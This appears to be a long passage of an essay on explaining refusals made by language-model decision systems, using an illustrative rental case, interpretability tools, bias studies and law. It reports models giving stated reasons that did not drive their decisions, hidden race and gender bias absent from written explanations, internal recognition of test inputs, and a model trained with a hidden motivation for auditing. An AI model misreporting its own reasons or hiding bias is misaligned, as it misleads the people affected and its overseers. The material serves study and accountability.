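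The rental case supports their objection. Suppose a manager ignores the late payment, checks the income against the handbook and upholds the refusal because 2.3 is less than the required 2.5. That reason is correct, but without the employment gap, the model refused only 44% of the time at the same income. If managers review only the refusals, more than half of such applicants without a gap get a flat despite failing the same income test. The agency would be enforcing its income rule mainly against people with gaps, even though every refusal letter would give a correct reason.

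If the model reacted to ethnicity instead of employment gaps, the agency could discriminate unlawfully through a series of individually justified letters. Pesch notes that authorities must treat similar cases alike, but an official who checks one draft at a time cannot notice such unequal treatment. Someone can detect it only by editing the file or comparing the refusals with the approvals.

Human officials can also apply a rule selectively, but a model is easier to test. The agency can rerun a file through its model with one fact changed, which it can't do with a manager, so it has less excuse for not knowing when its model does this. However, one model may decide every application the agency receives, so a hidden preference would affect all of them in the same direction, while the quirks of several managers might partly cancel out.

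### When a deployer may adopt the model's reasons

A deployer is responsible for the reasons it sends out, even if nobody has checked them. In the humanities case, the government could not disown the rationales its employee had copied from ChatGPT. But being responsible for the text does not make it anyone's judgment, and Pesch's argument requires that a person actually made the decision.

That person should be willing to refuse on the stated ground alone. The late payment fails this test because it fits none of the specific grounds in the prompt. A manager could adopt it only by arguing that one late payment makes a tenant unreliable. The income shortfall passes, provided the manager would have refused this applicant even without the gap in the file. The surest way to check is for the manager to read the file and write down a decision before seeing the model's draft.

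If the agency wants to rely on the income rule, it also has to apply the rule to the people it accepts. It should check approved applications for incomes below 2.5 times the rent and treat them the same way as the refused ones. If it is happy with many of those approvals, the income rule is not its real reason for refusing anyone.

Adoption helps the agency less where the law requires an account of causes, as US credit law and the GDPR do. A manager who decides the case afresh can report their own factors. But if the manager sees only the applications that the model has marked for refusal, the gap has still helped determine whose income is reviewed again. An accurate account would have to include the model's part in that selection, and the agency needs its edits to identify that part.

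It is also uncertain whether managers really decide afresh. Pesch warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output, and expects convincing reasons to make it worse. Signing a finished draft is easier than examining a file, and the two look the same to an outsider. As one remedy, Pesch mentions a system that sometimes inserts errors into its drafts and tells the officials that it does so.

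The agency could use the same idea to test the managers who review its drafts. It might put a false reason, such as unpaid rent, into 20 drafts and stop those letters before they go out. If managers sign, say, 15 of them, their signatures are not evidence that they have adopted the reasons in the letters as their own. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the agency could then owe the applicant an explanation of what the model did.

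## Looking inside the model

The agency's edits showed that the employment gap made refusal more likely, and the model's stated reasons never mentioned it. Neither result shows how the model interpreted eight months out of work. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the calculations inside a model, where such an interpretation would have to occur. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this field with local explainability, which starts from the model's predictions on particular tasks, as the tests on the rental file do.

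### Activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, every layer produces an activation, a list of usually several thousand numbers, according to Hugging Face's *J-Space*. Each layer takes the list from the layer before and adds to it. In the first layer, the list identifies little more than the token itself, and by the last it determines what the model writes next. In the layers between, the activations at the words "not working, March to October" could include anything the model has inferred from those words.

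The model's parameters are the same for every applicant, but its activations differ from file to file. An internal explanation of one refusal therefore has to refer to the activations for that file.

A single number in the list is often hard to interpret, so researchers look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers. If **h** is an activation and **u** is a direction of length 1, the sum

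⟨**h**, **u**⟩ = *h*₁*u*₁ + *h*₂*u*₂ + …

measures how far the activation extends in that direction. If the sum is consistently high for texts about illness and low for other texts, **u** may represent illness.

### Tools that read activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. To build a probe for health, a researcher would collect activations from files that do and don't describe a sick applicant and fit a direction that separates the two groups. If the probe also works on new files, the activations contain information about health, but the model may not use it. The rental file might include a date of birth, for instance, and a probe could then detect the applicant's age even if age had no effect on the decision.

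A probe finds only the concept its builder chose. A sparse autoencoder needs no such choice. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a very long list:

**h** ≈ *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + …

Each **d** is a fixed direction and each *a* is the strength of that feature. Most strengths are zero on any one token. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the activation accurately from few features. Researchers, or another language model, then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a feature for "genres of music that express discontent". A label summarises the texts that activate a feature, so it is evidence of correlation too.

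Newer tools produce words directly. Anthropic researchers introduced one, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It calculates how a small change in an activation would alter the likelihood of each token in the model's vocabulary, now or later in the text. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts to give a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model write. If "illness" ranked high at the dates of the employment gap, the agency would have a hypothesis to test, even though the word appeared nowhere in the file.

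A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in whole sentences. One copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction. It does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They nevertheless found that the descriptions became more informative during training and revealed user traits that the model could infer from context, such as gender or occupation.

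These descriptions can include things the model's output leaves out. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions indicated that Claude identified the input as a test for 26% of the problems in a common programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. But the descriptions also contain invented details. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. A reader can check a quotation against the text, but an invented inference about the applicant's health would be much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes in the descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

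### Tracing a path to the answer

An attribution graph links features into a path from the input to the output. Researchers replace parts of the model with more readable features, then calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones on a given prompt. In Amodei's example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The word "Dallas" activates a feature for Texas, which together with a feature for "capital" leads to "Austin".

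Such graphs also let researchers compare a model's calculation with its account of that calculation. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

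The school method is correct and gives 95, so nobody could have found the discrepancy by checking the explanation. The model had learned from text how people explain addition, and had separately learned a way to add. However, the graph covers one short sum and only approximates what the model did.

### Tools that change activations

To show that a feature causes a decision, researchers have to intervene on the feature. Steering strengthens or weakens a feature while the model runs, and ablation removes it. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. If removing a feature changes the refusal rate while the prompt and file stay the same, that feature is a cause in the sense used throughout the rental case.

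Internal edits need a control, as prompt edits do. Removing any large component might disturb the model, so the tester should also remove a random direction of similar size and compare the results.

| Tool | What it can show about the gap | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Information about health is present in the activations | Whether the model uses it |
| Sparse autoencoder | A feature labelled "illness" is active at the dates of the gap | Whether the label is right and the feature affects the verdict |
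| Jacobian lens or text description | "Illness" is a plausible reading of the activation | Whether the reading is faithful |
| Attribution graph | A possible path leads from the gap through "illness" to "refuse" | Whether the original model depends on that path |
| Steering or ablation | Changing the "illness" feature changes the refusal rate | Whether the feature represents only illness |

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

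In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) edited the internals of models making decisions about people. They gave the models real résumés from information technology workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. Copies of a résumé differed only in names and pronouns, which suggested a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fairness.

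With a simple prompt, the instructions appeared to work. All four open-weight models had racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

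Women also had an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text left gaps of similar size, although those passages had seemed a likely explanation.

When the three commercial models had to write a short explanation before deciding, the racial gap disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this condition because the newer model rejected almost everyone. A bias test on a simplified prompt can therefore miss bias that appears in use. The lettings agency would have to test names with its actual system prompt and handbook, and repeat the test after each change to either.

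Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the written explanations. Karvonen and Marks also tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its trained reasoning turned on, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For the 63 résumés whose result changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, they found no mention of either in the model's reasoning.

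In one pair, the model accepted a résumé under the name "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same résumé under the name "Todd Baker". Both explanations noted the military background and the résumé's poor format. The model wrote that Williams's core skills were transferable, but counted Baker's lack of experience at a modern technology company as a reason for rejection. Chance may explain some of the 63 changes, but it does not explain a consistent advantage for one group.

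#### Removing the internal directions

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of the four open-weight models. They used a separate set of short, artificial decision scenarios to find a direction for race and another for gender:

1. Run the model on scenarios that describe people from each of two groups, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and scale the result by how much each number normally varies. This gives the direction **u**.
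3. Measure how far each group's average extends along **u**, and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. While the model reads a résumé, replace every activation **h** with **h** − (⟨**h**, **u**⟩ − *b*)**u**.

After the last step, every activation has the same value, *b*, along **u**. If the averages for the two groups are 3 and −1, for example, the edit sets every activation to 1 in that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did this at every token and in every layer. Setting the value to zero instead had left some models unable to give valid answers.

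The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5. The edit also worked when the résumé contained no name. To test this, Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly White university, such as Emory. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and neutralising the directions found from the artificial scenarios greatly reduced this advantage.

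Editing the résumés had already shown that the college affected the decision, but a college can suggest prestige or region as well as race. The internal edit provides evidence that much of the college's effect ran through a representation the model also uses for race. The direction could include other traits that the scenarios associate with race, so the edit does not prove that race was the only factor.

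The edit's side effects varied by model. On a standard test of general knowledge, two models lost less than half a percentage point, while the two Gemma-3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, the smaller Gemma-3 model's average acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can hardly explain the whole rise. Closing an 11-point gap by raising one group to the level of the other increases the average by only about 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap as well would still leave part of the rise unexplained. The edit probably also made the model less strict.

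The study had less success with sparse autoencoders. Models whose answers were influenced by more race and gender features tended to be more biased in realistic settings, but the sample was small and the analysis involved many choices. Attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence that editing a model's internals can reduce a known bias than that the tools can find an unknown one.

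### What the employment gap represents

The same method could test whether the rental model treats the gap as a sign of poor health or of age. Adding an explanation of the gap to the file is easier, but it gives the model new information, whereas an internal edit leaves the file unchanged.

Suppose the provider agrees to run the test on the agency's stored case. It first calculates a health direction from pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's health. It should check this direction on new pairs, including some about money trouble, since illness and money trouble often appear together in text. It then neutralises the direction while the model processes the applicant's file, with and without the gap, and does the same for an age direction and a random one.

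| Activations | Refusals in 50 runs with the gap (illustrative) | Refusals in 50 runs without the gap (illustrative) | Effect of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41 | 22 | 38 points |
| Health direction neutralised | 26 | 21 | 10 points |
| Age direction neutralised | 40 | 22 | 36 points |
| Random direction neutralised | 41 | 21 | 40 points |

In this example, neutralising the health direction removes 28 of the 38 points, while the other edits change little. The model therefore appears to refuse the applicant partly because it treats the gap as a sign of illness. When the application has no gap, the health edit hardly changes the refusal rate, so the edit does not simply make the model more lenient.

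The 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 2 to 54 points, so the provider should repeat the test with more runs before the agency relies on the result. With 200 runs in each cell and the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 15 to 41 points.

This finding would change what the agency has to tell the applicant. Colorado's August draft requires a deployer to disclose an inference behind a principal reason, and the agency could not identify one from the edited files alone. An inference about illness could also expose the agency to a claim of disability discrimination. The applicant might rebut the inference with evidence that the gap had nothing to do with health, but the better remedy is for the agency to stop the model from inferring illness.

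Even if the health edit had made no difference, the model could still have relied on health. It might represent health along several directions, or the direction derived from the invented applications might capture health poorly.

### Incomplete and competing descriptions

Interpretability tools still leave out much of what a model does. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. By that estimate, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's concepts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and even those graphs showed only part of the mechanism.

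The parts that a reconstruction leaves out can affect the result. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers replaced a model's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate applies to the autoencoders of 2024, but a reconstruction that loses that much could easily lose whatever tipped a borderline application towards refusal.

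Text descriptions have a similar problem. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motivation and asked an automated auditor to find it. Without the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time when it used a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time when it didn't. Even with the tool, it usually failed.

Several descriptions can also fit the same activation equally well. The Jacobian lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it has more directions than an activation has values. Its developers note that there is therefore no unique way to divide an activation among these directions. As an invented example with only two values, suppose "unemployed" has the direction (1, 0), "unwell" has (0, 1) and "unfit" has (1, 1). The activation (1, 1) then equals "unemployed" plus "unwell", but also "unfit" alone.

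Researchers usually prefer the description with the fewest parts. The lens's developers also limit how many directions they combine, though they call the exact limit somewhat arbitrary. An applicant would learn of two concerns from the first description but only one, different concern from the second. To choose between them, a tester would have to find an intervention for which the two descriptions imply different refusal rates.

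Researchers also disagree about which units to describe. Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons, the basic units of the network, each seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this impression was largely mistaken. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of the units in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. The audits behind this estimate are preliminary, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

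If Cammarata is right, researchers can study the network itself instead of an approximation that loses information. But they still need an intervention to find out what part a neuron played in a particular refusal, because its usual function does not establish that.

### Cost and access

Some of these tools need little computation to run. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis of the Jacobian lens, found that monitoring a model as it writes adds almost no computation if the list of words is small. The neutralising edit in the hiring study takes only a few arithmetic operations per activation. Most of the work is in building the directions and running the case enough times, which for the rental table means 400 runs.

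Written descriptions take much more computation, because a natural language autoencoder produces hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. If, for illustration, the rental file has 3,000 tokens and each description has 300, describing a single layer in a single run takes 900,000 tokens. A tester would have to limit the descriptions to a few activations, such as those at the employment dates and just before the verdict. Attribution graphs also take human time. In 2025 Anthropic estimated a few hours for a prompt of tens of words, far shorter than a rental application.

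For most deployers, access is a greater obstacle than cost. A hosted service returns text and doesn't let customers see or edit the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks measured bias in commercial models from their outputs, but could test the internal edit only on open-weight models. The lettings agency is in the same position, and its provider may have no duty to run the test for it.

The agency could switch to an open-weight model for future decisions, but examining that model would not explain why the hosted one refused this applicant. Free tools for open-weight models include trained natural language autoencoders and an improved Jacobian lens that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present as preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*. A deployer that expects to need internal evidence has to choose a model it can inspect before making any decisions.

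### Whether legal explanations need these tools

Amodei argued in 2025 that the inability to see inside models is "literally a legal blocker" for some uses, and gave mortgage assessments as an example. On this view, better interpretability would open regulated markets to language models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument, since Amodei says in the same essay that the company will try to sell interpretability in industries that place a high value on explained decisions.

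The law is less demanding about internals than this suggests. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, points out that explaining a model's choice at the deepest level would require visibility into details like token embeddings and attention weights. The firm considers that almost certainly unnecessary for an AI-generated cover picture. It contrasts the picture with a refused mortgage, where the applicant might receive a letter citing a low credit score and a high debt-to-income ratio. Those reasons concern the applicant's finances and don't mention attention weights.

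US credit law requires a lender's reasons to be specific and accurate, but does not require the lender to find them with interpretability tools. In the EU, the Court of Justice has held that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, and an attribution graph with hundreds of features would be no easier for an applicant to understand. The obstacle for a lender is the lack of reliable reasons, and testing the model on edited files can sometimes supply them without access to its internals. Amodei's argument is stronger where the reason is an inference that appears in neither the file nor the output, as in the health example.

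Large interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

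One reason for the change is that models are increasingly able to solve problems without written reasoning, which Lindsey illustrates with Claude Mythos 5.2. The team also investigates incidents in which Claude behaved badly, and often needs to find out which factors in the context drove a decision. A refused applicant wants to know the same thing, but Anthropic has its own specialists and full access to the model.

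Current tools are more useful for suggesting causes than for confirming them. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, an outside researcher commissioned by Anthropic expects the Jacobian lens to be a "useful (but limited)" way to generate hypotheses about unusual behaviour. Individual neurons have similar uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steer open-weight models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that it is uncertain how far such results carry over to commercial models with unpublished designs.

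If a lens reading suggested "illness" at the dates of the gap, the agency should therefore not cite illness in its letter until the provider had neutralised the health direction and counted the refusals. If the provider declined, the agency could still test the hypothesis by adding a sentence to the file saying that the applicant had spent the eight months travelling in good health. A fall in refusals would fit the hypothesis, but it would also fit a model that responds to unexplained gaps whatever their cause.

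## Writing the explanation, and what to do when none can be given

The agency now has a stored record, the prompt and handbook, hundreds of test runs and the reasons the model generated. The applicant needs a letter of a few short paragraphs. Each kind of evidence can support some sentences in that letter but not others.

| Evidence | A sentence it can support | A sentence it cannot support alone |
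|---|---|---|
| Stored record | "The system received your payslips and employment dates." | "It counted them against you." |
| Prompt and handbook | "We told the system to refuse anyone who does not appear reliable overall." | "It refused you on that ground." |
| Runs without an instruction or passage | "That instruction made refusal more likely." | "It applied the instruction to your employment gap." |
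| Runs with an edited file | "With a higher income, the system would very probably have accepted you." | "It took the gap as a sign of illness." |
| The model's stated reasons | "The system gave your late payment as its reason." | "Your late payment was the reason." |
| Edits to the model's activations | "The system partly treated the gap as a sign of illness." | "It relied on nothing else." |

The agency can rank the two reasons in the letter, but it should not use the test results to assign each a share of the refusal, such as "income 65%, employment gap 35%". The two measured effects, 72 and 38 percentage points, add up to 110, more than the refusal rate of 82%, because the gap matters mainly when the income is too low.

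### When the evidence disagrees

In the rental case, the handbook points to income, the edited files point to income and the gap, and the model's explanation mostly cites the late payment. The agency should rely on the edited files when it states what caused the refusal. It should also tell the applicant that the prompt and handbook contain a rule about income but none about the gap.

A test can refute the model's stated reason only as far as the test's precision allows. The late payment could still have an effect of up to 20 points, so the agency can leave it out of the main reasons but can't write that it played no part. The agency would need about 275 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point effect. Those runs would be worth doing while the model is still available, because the model's stated reasons included the late payment so often.

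A manager's reasons can also differ from the factors that influenced the model's recommendation. Contestability summarises Thornhill's comment on the Colorado rules, which distinguishes the factors behind a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. If a manager upholds the refusal on income alone, the letter should give that reason and separately report what influenced the model's recommendation.

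### A letter to the applicant

The following draft assumes that no manager reviewed the refusal and that the provider declined to test the model's activations. As before, all figures are illustrative, and the rent is £1,000 a month.

> An automated system refused your application for the flat. The main reason was your income. We ask for an income of 2.5 times the rent, or £2,500 a month, and your payslips show £2,300. The eight months you spent out of work, from March to October, also counted against you. We have no rule about employment gaps, but we told the system to refuse anyone who "does not appear reliable overall", and our tests indicate that it applied this instruction to the gap. We ran your application again with some facts changed and found that the system would very probably have accepted you with an income of £2,500 and everything else the same. Chance also plays a part. When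 we ran your application 50 more times without changing it, the system approved it 9 times. If any of these facts are wrong, or you think the gap should not count, you can reply to us and a manager who has not seen the system's answer will decide your application.

The wording follows the strength of the evidence. The explanation uses "indicate", which is weaker than "very probably", because the test that linked the gap to the reliability instruction had a much wider margin of error.

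Three shorter letters would be easier to produce:

- **Pasted prompt:** "Our system refuses applicants if the income test fails, if rent is unpaid, if documents are missing, or if the applicant does not appear reliable overall."
- **Late payment:** "We refused your application because you have paid rent late."
- **Overall assessment:** "Following an overall assessment, your application did not meet our criteria."

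The table marks all four letters against the six legal tests set out earlier.

| Test | Combined letter | Pasted prompt | Late payment | Overall assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which data were used | Passes: income and employment dates | Fails: lists grounds, not the applicant's data | Fails: names an item with no detectable effect | Fails |
| What was actually applied | Passes, as far as the tests can show | Fails: gives only the instructions | Fails | Fails |
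| Main reasons | Passes | Fails: leaves four possible grounds | Fails: specific but wrong | Fails |
| What would have changed the result | Passes | Fails | Fails: without the late payment, the model still refused 39 times in 50 | Fails |
| Intelligibility | Passes | Partly: the applicant has to guess which ground applied | Passes | Fails: there is nothing to understand |
| Accuracy | Passes | Accurate about the instructions, not about the refusal | Fails | Too vague to check |

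The late-payment letter is the most dangerous of the three because it is short, specific and believable. An agency could produce it by ticking "rental history" on a standard form, without querying the model. An appendix to Regulation B, reprinted by the regulations website CustomsMobile, warns against this with the example of a lender that considers only references from banks. That lender should give "insufficient bank references" as its reason, not "insufficient credit references". The late-payment letter is less accurate than the lender's wrong answer, because it names a different fact.

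### Whether the letter helps the applicant contest the refusal

A refused applicant may want to meet the agency's criteria next time or to show that this refusal was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) treats these as separate aims and argues that common explanation methods, including counterfactual explanations, have limited value for the second. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) also expresses doubt that a counterfactual would give someone enough information to contest a decision in court.

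Wachter and colleagues were more optimistic. They pointed out that someone who learns that low income led to a refusal can object that the lender's figures were inaccurate or incomplete.

Both views can be right, because they concern different objections. The sentence about £2,500 tells the applicant which figure to check if the agency misread a payslip, but it gives them nothing to object to if the figures are correct. The stronger objection is that the agency penalised a gap without having a rule about gaps. The applicant can raise it only because the letter combines a test result with the wording of the prompt.

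The legal remedies differ too. In Colorado, according to Zweifel-Keegan, people can have inaccurate personal data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. Under these rules, the applicant could have the £2,300 figure corrected but would need human review to challenge the view that a gap makes a tenant unreliable.

*Conceptualising Contestability* also warns that an organisation could choose what it discloses, and how, to make a challenge less likely. The agency could do this by deleting the paragraph about the gap. Every remaining sentence would be true, but most applicants would see no point in disputing a £200 shortfall.

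These arguments don't establish how many applicants would understand the letter. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) observes that researchers agree that contesting decisions is important but have written much less about what an explanation must do to make that possible. The agency could test the letter on 20 people who know nothing about the system, asking them which facts counted, whether the agency has a rule about gaps, and what they would dispute. If several of them take "very probably" as a promise, the agency should reword that sentence before sending the letter.

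### When no accurate explanation is possible

Sometimes the agency won't be able to give an accurate explanation. The provider may have retired the model before anyone ran the tests, or no edit may change the refusal rate by more than a few points. The agency should then say that it can't determine the reason. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, an Austrian court in the dispute over the refused phone contract found that Dun & Bradstreet had, at the very least, not sufficiently explained why it could not provide the information.

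Admitting that the reasons are missing does not replace them, so someone has to decide the application again. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft describes what such a review should involve. The reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. No automated decision system may assist. The reviewer's reasons must refer to the evidence in the case instead of repeating the system's general logic. The applicant must receive these reasons within 45 days of asking for the review.

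In one of the draft's examples, which is close to the rental case, a property company's system advises against renewing a lease, although the tenant has always paid in full and on time and the data are all correct. The reviewer suspects a malfunction and examines the system. If the company can't correct it, the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence from the beginning. Crenshaw objects that the review standards in the later interim draft are more prescriptive than the statute, which requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision.

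A fresh decision helps one applicant but does not change the system. Suppose the agency tests 30 refusals and finds a stable reason for only 12. Managers would have to decide the other 18 themselves. The system would then save little work, so the agency should withdraw it. The agency should also suspend a system whose reasons are clear but unlawful, such as an inference about illness, until it has removed the cause.

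### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should avoid this situation by using interpretable models from the start. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model has a restricted form that people can read, such as a short list of rules.

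Rudin mainly objects to explanations that come from a second, simpler model built to imitate the black box. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about a tenth of the cases, and the recipient can't tell which. Even a close imitation may rely on different facts. A model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record might be easy to imitate with a rule about race, because race is correlated with both, even though the model didn't use race.

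This objection applies less to the agency's tests, which rerun the actual system instead of imitating it. Their results hold, within the margins of error, for the handful of edits the agency tried. Someone who reads a short list of rules, however, can tell how the rules treat every case.

Rudin also disputes the belief that interpretable models are less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, requires more than 130 items of information. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules was about equally accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

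- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. Anyone can see that the first rule depends on sex, so the list is easy to contest, though not necessarily fair.

Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

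Rudin wrote this before language models could read an application file. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) addresses where complex models have an advantage by distinguishing noisy problems from those without noise. In a noisy problem, two identical cases can turn out differently, which limits how accurate any model can be. Many models then come close to that limit, and some are likely to be simple. In a problem without noise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a chair, each case has a fixed answer. Image recognition and language tasks are mostly of this kind, and complex neural networks dominate them.

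A rental application involves both kinds of problem. A tenant's payment behavior next year is noisy, since two people with identical files may behave differently, but the question of what monthly income a payslip shows usually has one right answer. This suggests using a language model to read the file and a simple rule to decide.

### Letting code apply the rule

In the redesigned system, the model extracts a few facts and never sees the question of whether to accept the applicant. Ordinary code then refuses the application if

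*I*/*R* < 2.5, or *A* > 0, or *M* > 0,

and otherwise approves it. Here *I* is the monthly income, *R* the rent, *A* the amount of unpaid rent and *M* the number of missing documents. The phrase "reliable overall" is gone, because the agency could not write it as a condition.

For this applicant, *I*/*R* is 2.3, and *A* and *M* are zero. If the model extracts the facts correctly, the results compare as follows:

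| File | Refusals in 50 runs, prompted system (illustrative) | Refusals in 50 runs, coded rule (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 41 | 50 |
| Income raised to 2.5 times the rent | 5 | 0 |
| Employment gap removed | 22 | 50 |
| Late payment removed | 39 | 50 |

The applicant now fails the income test every time, and neither the gap nor the late payment affects the decision. The agency can therefore remove "probably" from the letter and state that it would have accepted the application at £2,500.

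The redesign does not help this applicant, whose chance of approval falls from 18% to zero. It also refuses everyone with the same income and no gap, whom the prompted system approved more than half the time. If the agency finds that it doesn't want to refuse all of them, it should lower the threshold. The code shows that the threshold is 2.5, but not whether that is a good predictor of who will pay.

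A coded rule may also change the agency's legal duties. According to Crenshaw, Colorado's interim draft lets deployers cite consistently applied cut-offs to rebut the presumption that a system influenced a decision. The US Chamber of Commerce wants tools that only apply "if-then" rules to be exempt altogether, because they exercise no discretion. But the model that supplies the income figure has some discretion. Fisher Phillips notes that the proposed rules would also exempt tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review, but here the model's output goes to code rather than a person. The agency should assume it still owes an explanation.

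#### Evidence from public benefits

Benefit agencies' rules are much longer than the lettings agency's. *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), from the Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute at Georgetown University, tested language models on the rules for food assistance and Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, in seven US states. The researchers asked the models about eligibility, with and without the policy documents, and had them turn the policies into structured rules and software.

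Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, the online version of the results, reports that the models did better when the prompts were detailed and the policy logic was simple. Web chatbots gave mixed answers to eligibility questions and often risked presenting wrong information confidently. The researchers concluded that people must review the models' output.

The experiments used GPT-4o and chatbots of that period, and current models write much better code. The experiments also did not test how well a model extracts facts from a real applicant's file. They do support using a model to help draft the rules, since staff can check the code once before using it to decide thousands of cases, whereas a prompted system interprets the policy again for each case.

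Written rules also make decisions easier to trace. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an eligibility product that stores every version of its rules and links each result to the legislation behind it, though this is the developer's own description rather than an independent trial. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) encodes California's benefit rules and compares them with the reasons given in applicants' notices. This comparison can reveal a reason that the rules do not support, but it cannot detect when a reason fits the rules but was not the actual basis for the decision.

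### Criteria that resist coding

Some criteria are hard to write as conditions. No formula can determine whether a research proposal is original or whether a landlord's reference is a warning in polite language. Rudin concedes that some high-stakes applications might need a black box, though she had not encountered such an application in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. Much of that work used tabular data, so it is weaker evidence about judging a research proposal.

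The agency can avoid the problem by deciding what it means by a reliable tenant. If it means someone who pays rent and looks after the flat, it can replace the phrase with one condition about arrears and another about damage. But fixed conditions don't allow for unusual cases. A rule about income, for example, would exclude a retired applicant with large savings, so the agency needs a person who can make exceptions and record the reasons.

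When the agency cannot avoid a judgment about language, it can narrow that judgment. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes a system that does this for medical bills. Code determines which edition of the billing rules applies, whether each billing code exists, whether the quantities exceed the maximum, and whether two items exclude each other. A language model judges only whether the medical notes support an item. It receives the notes, the item and the relevant rule, and the system records each finding with the facts and any quotations it is based on.

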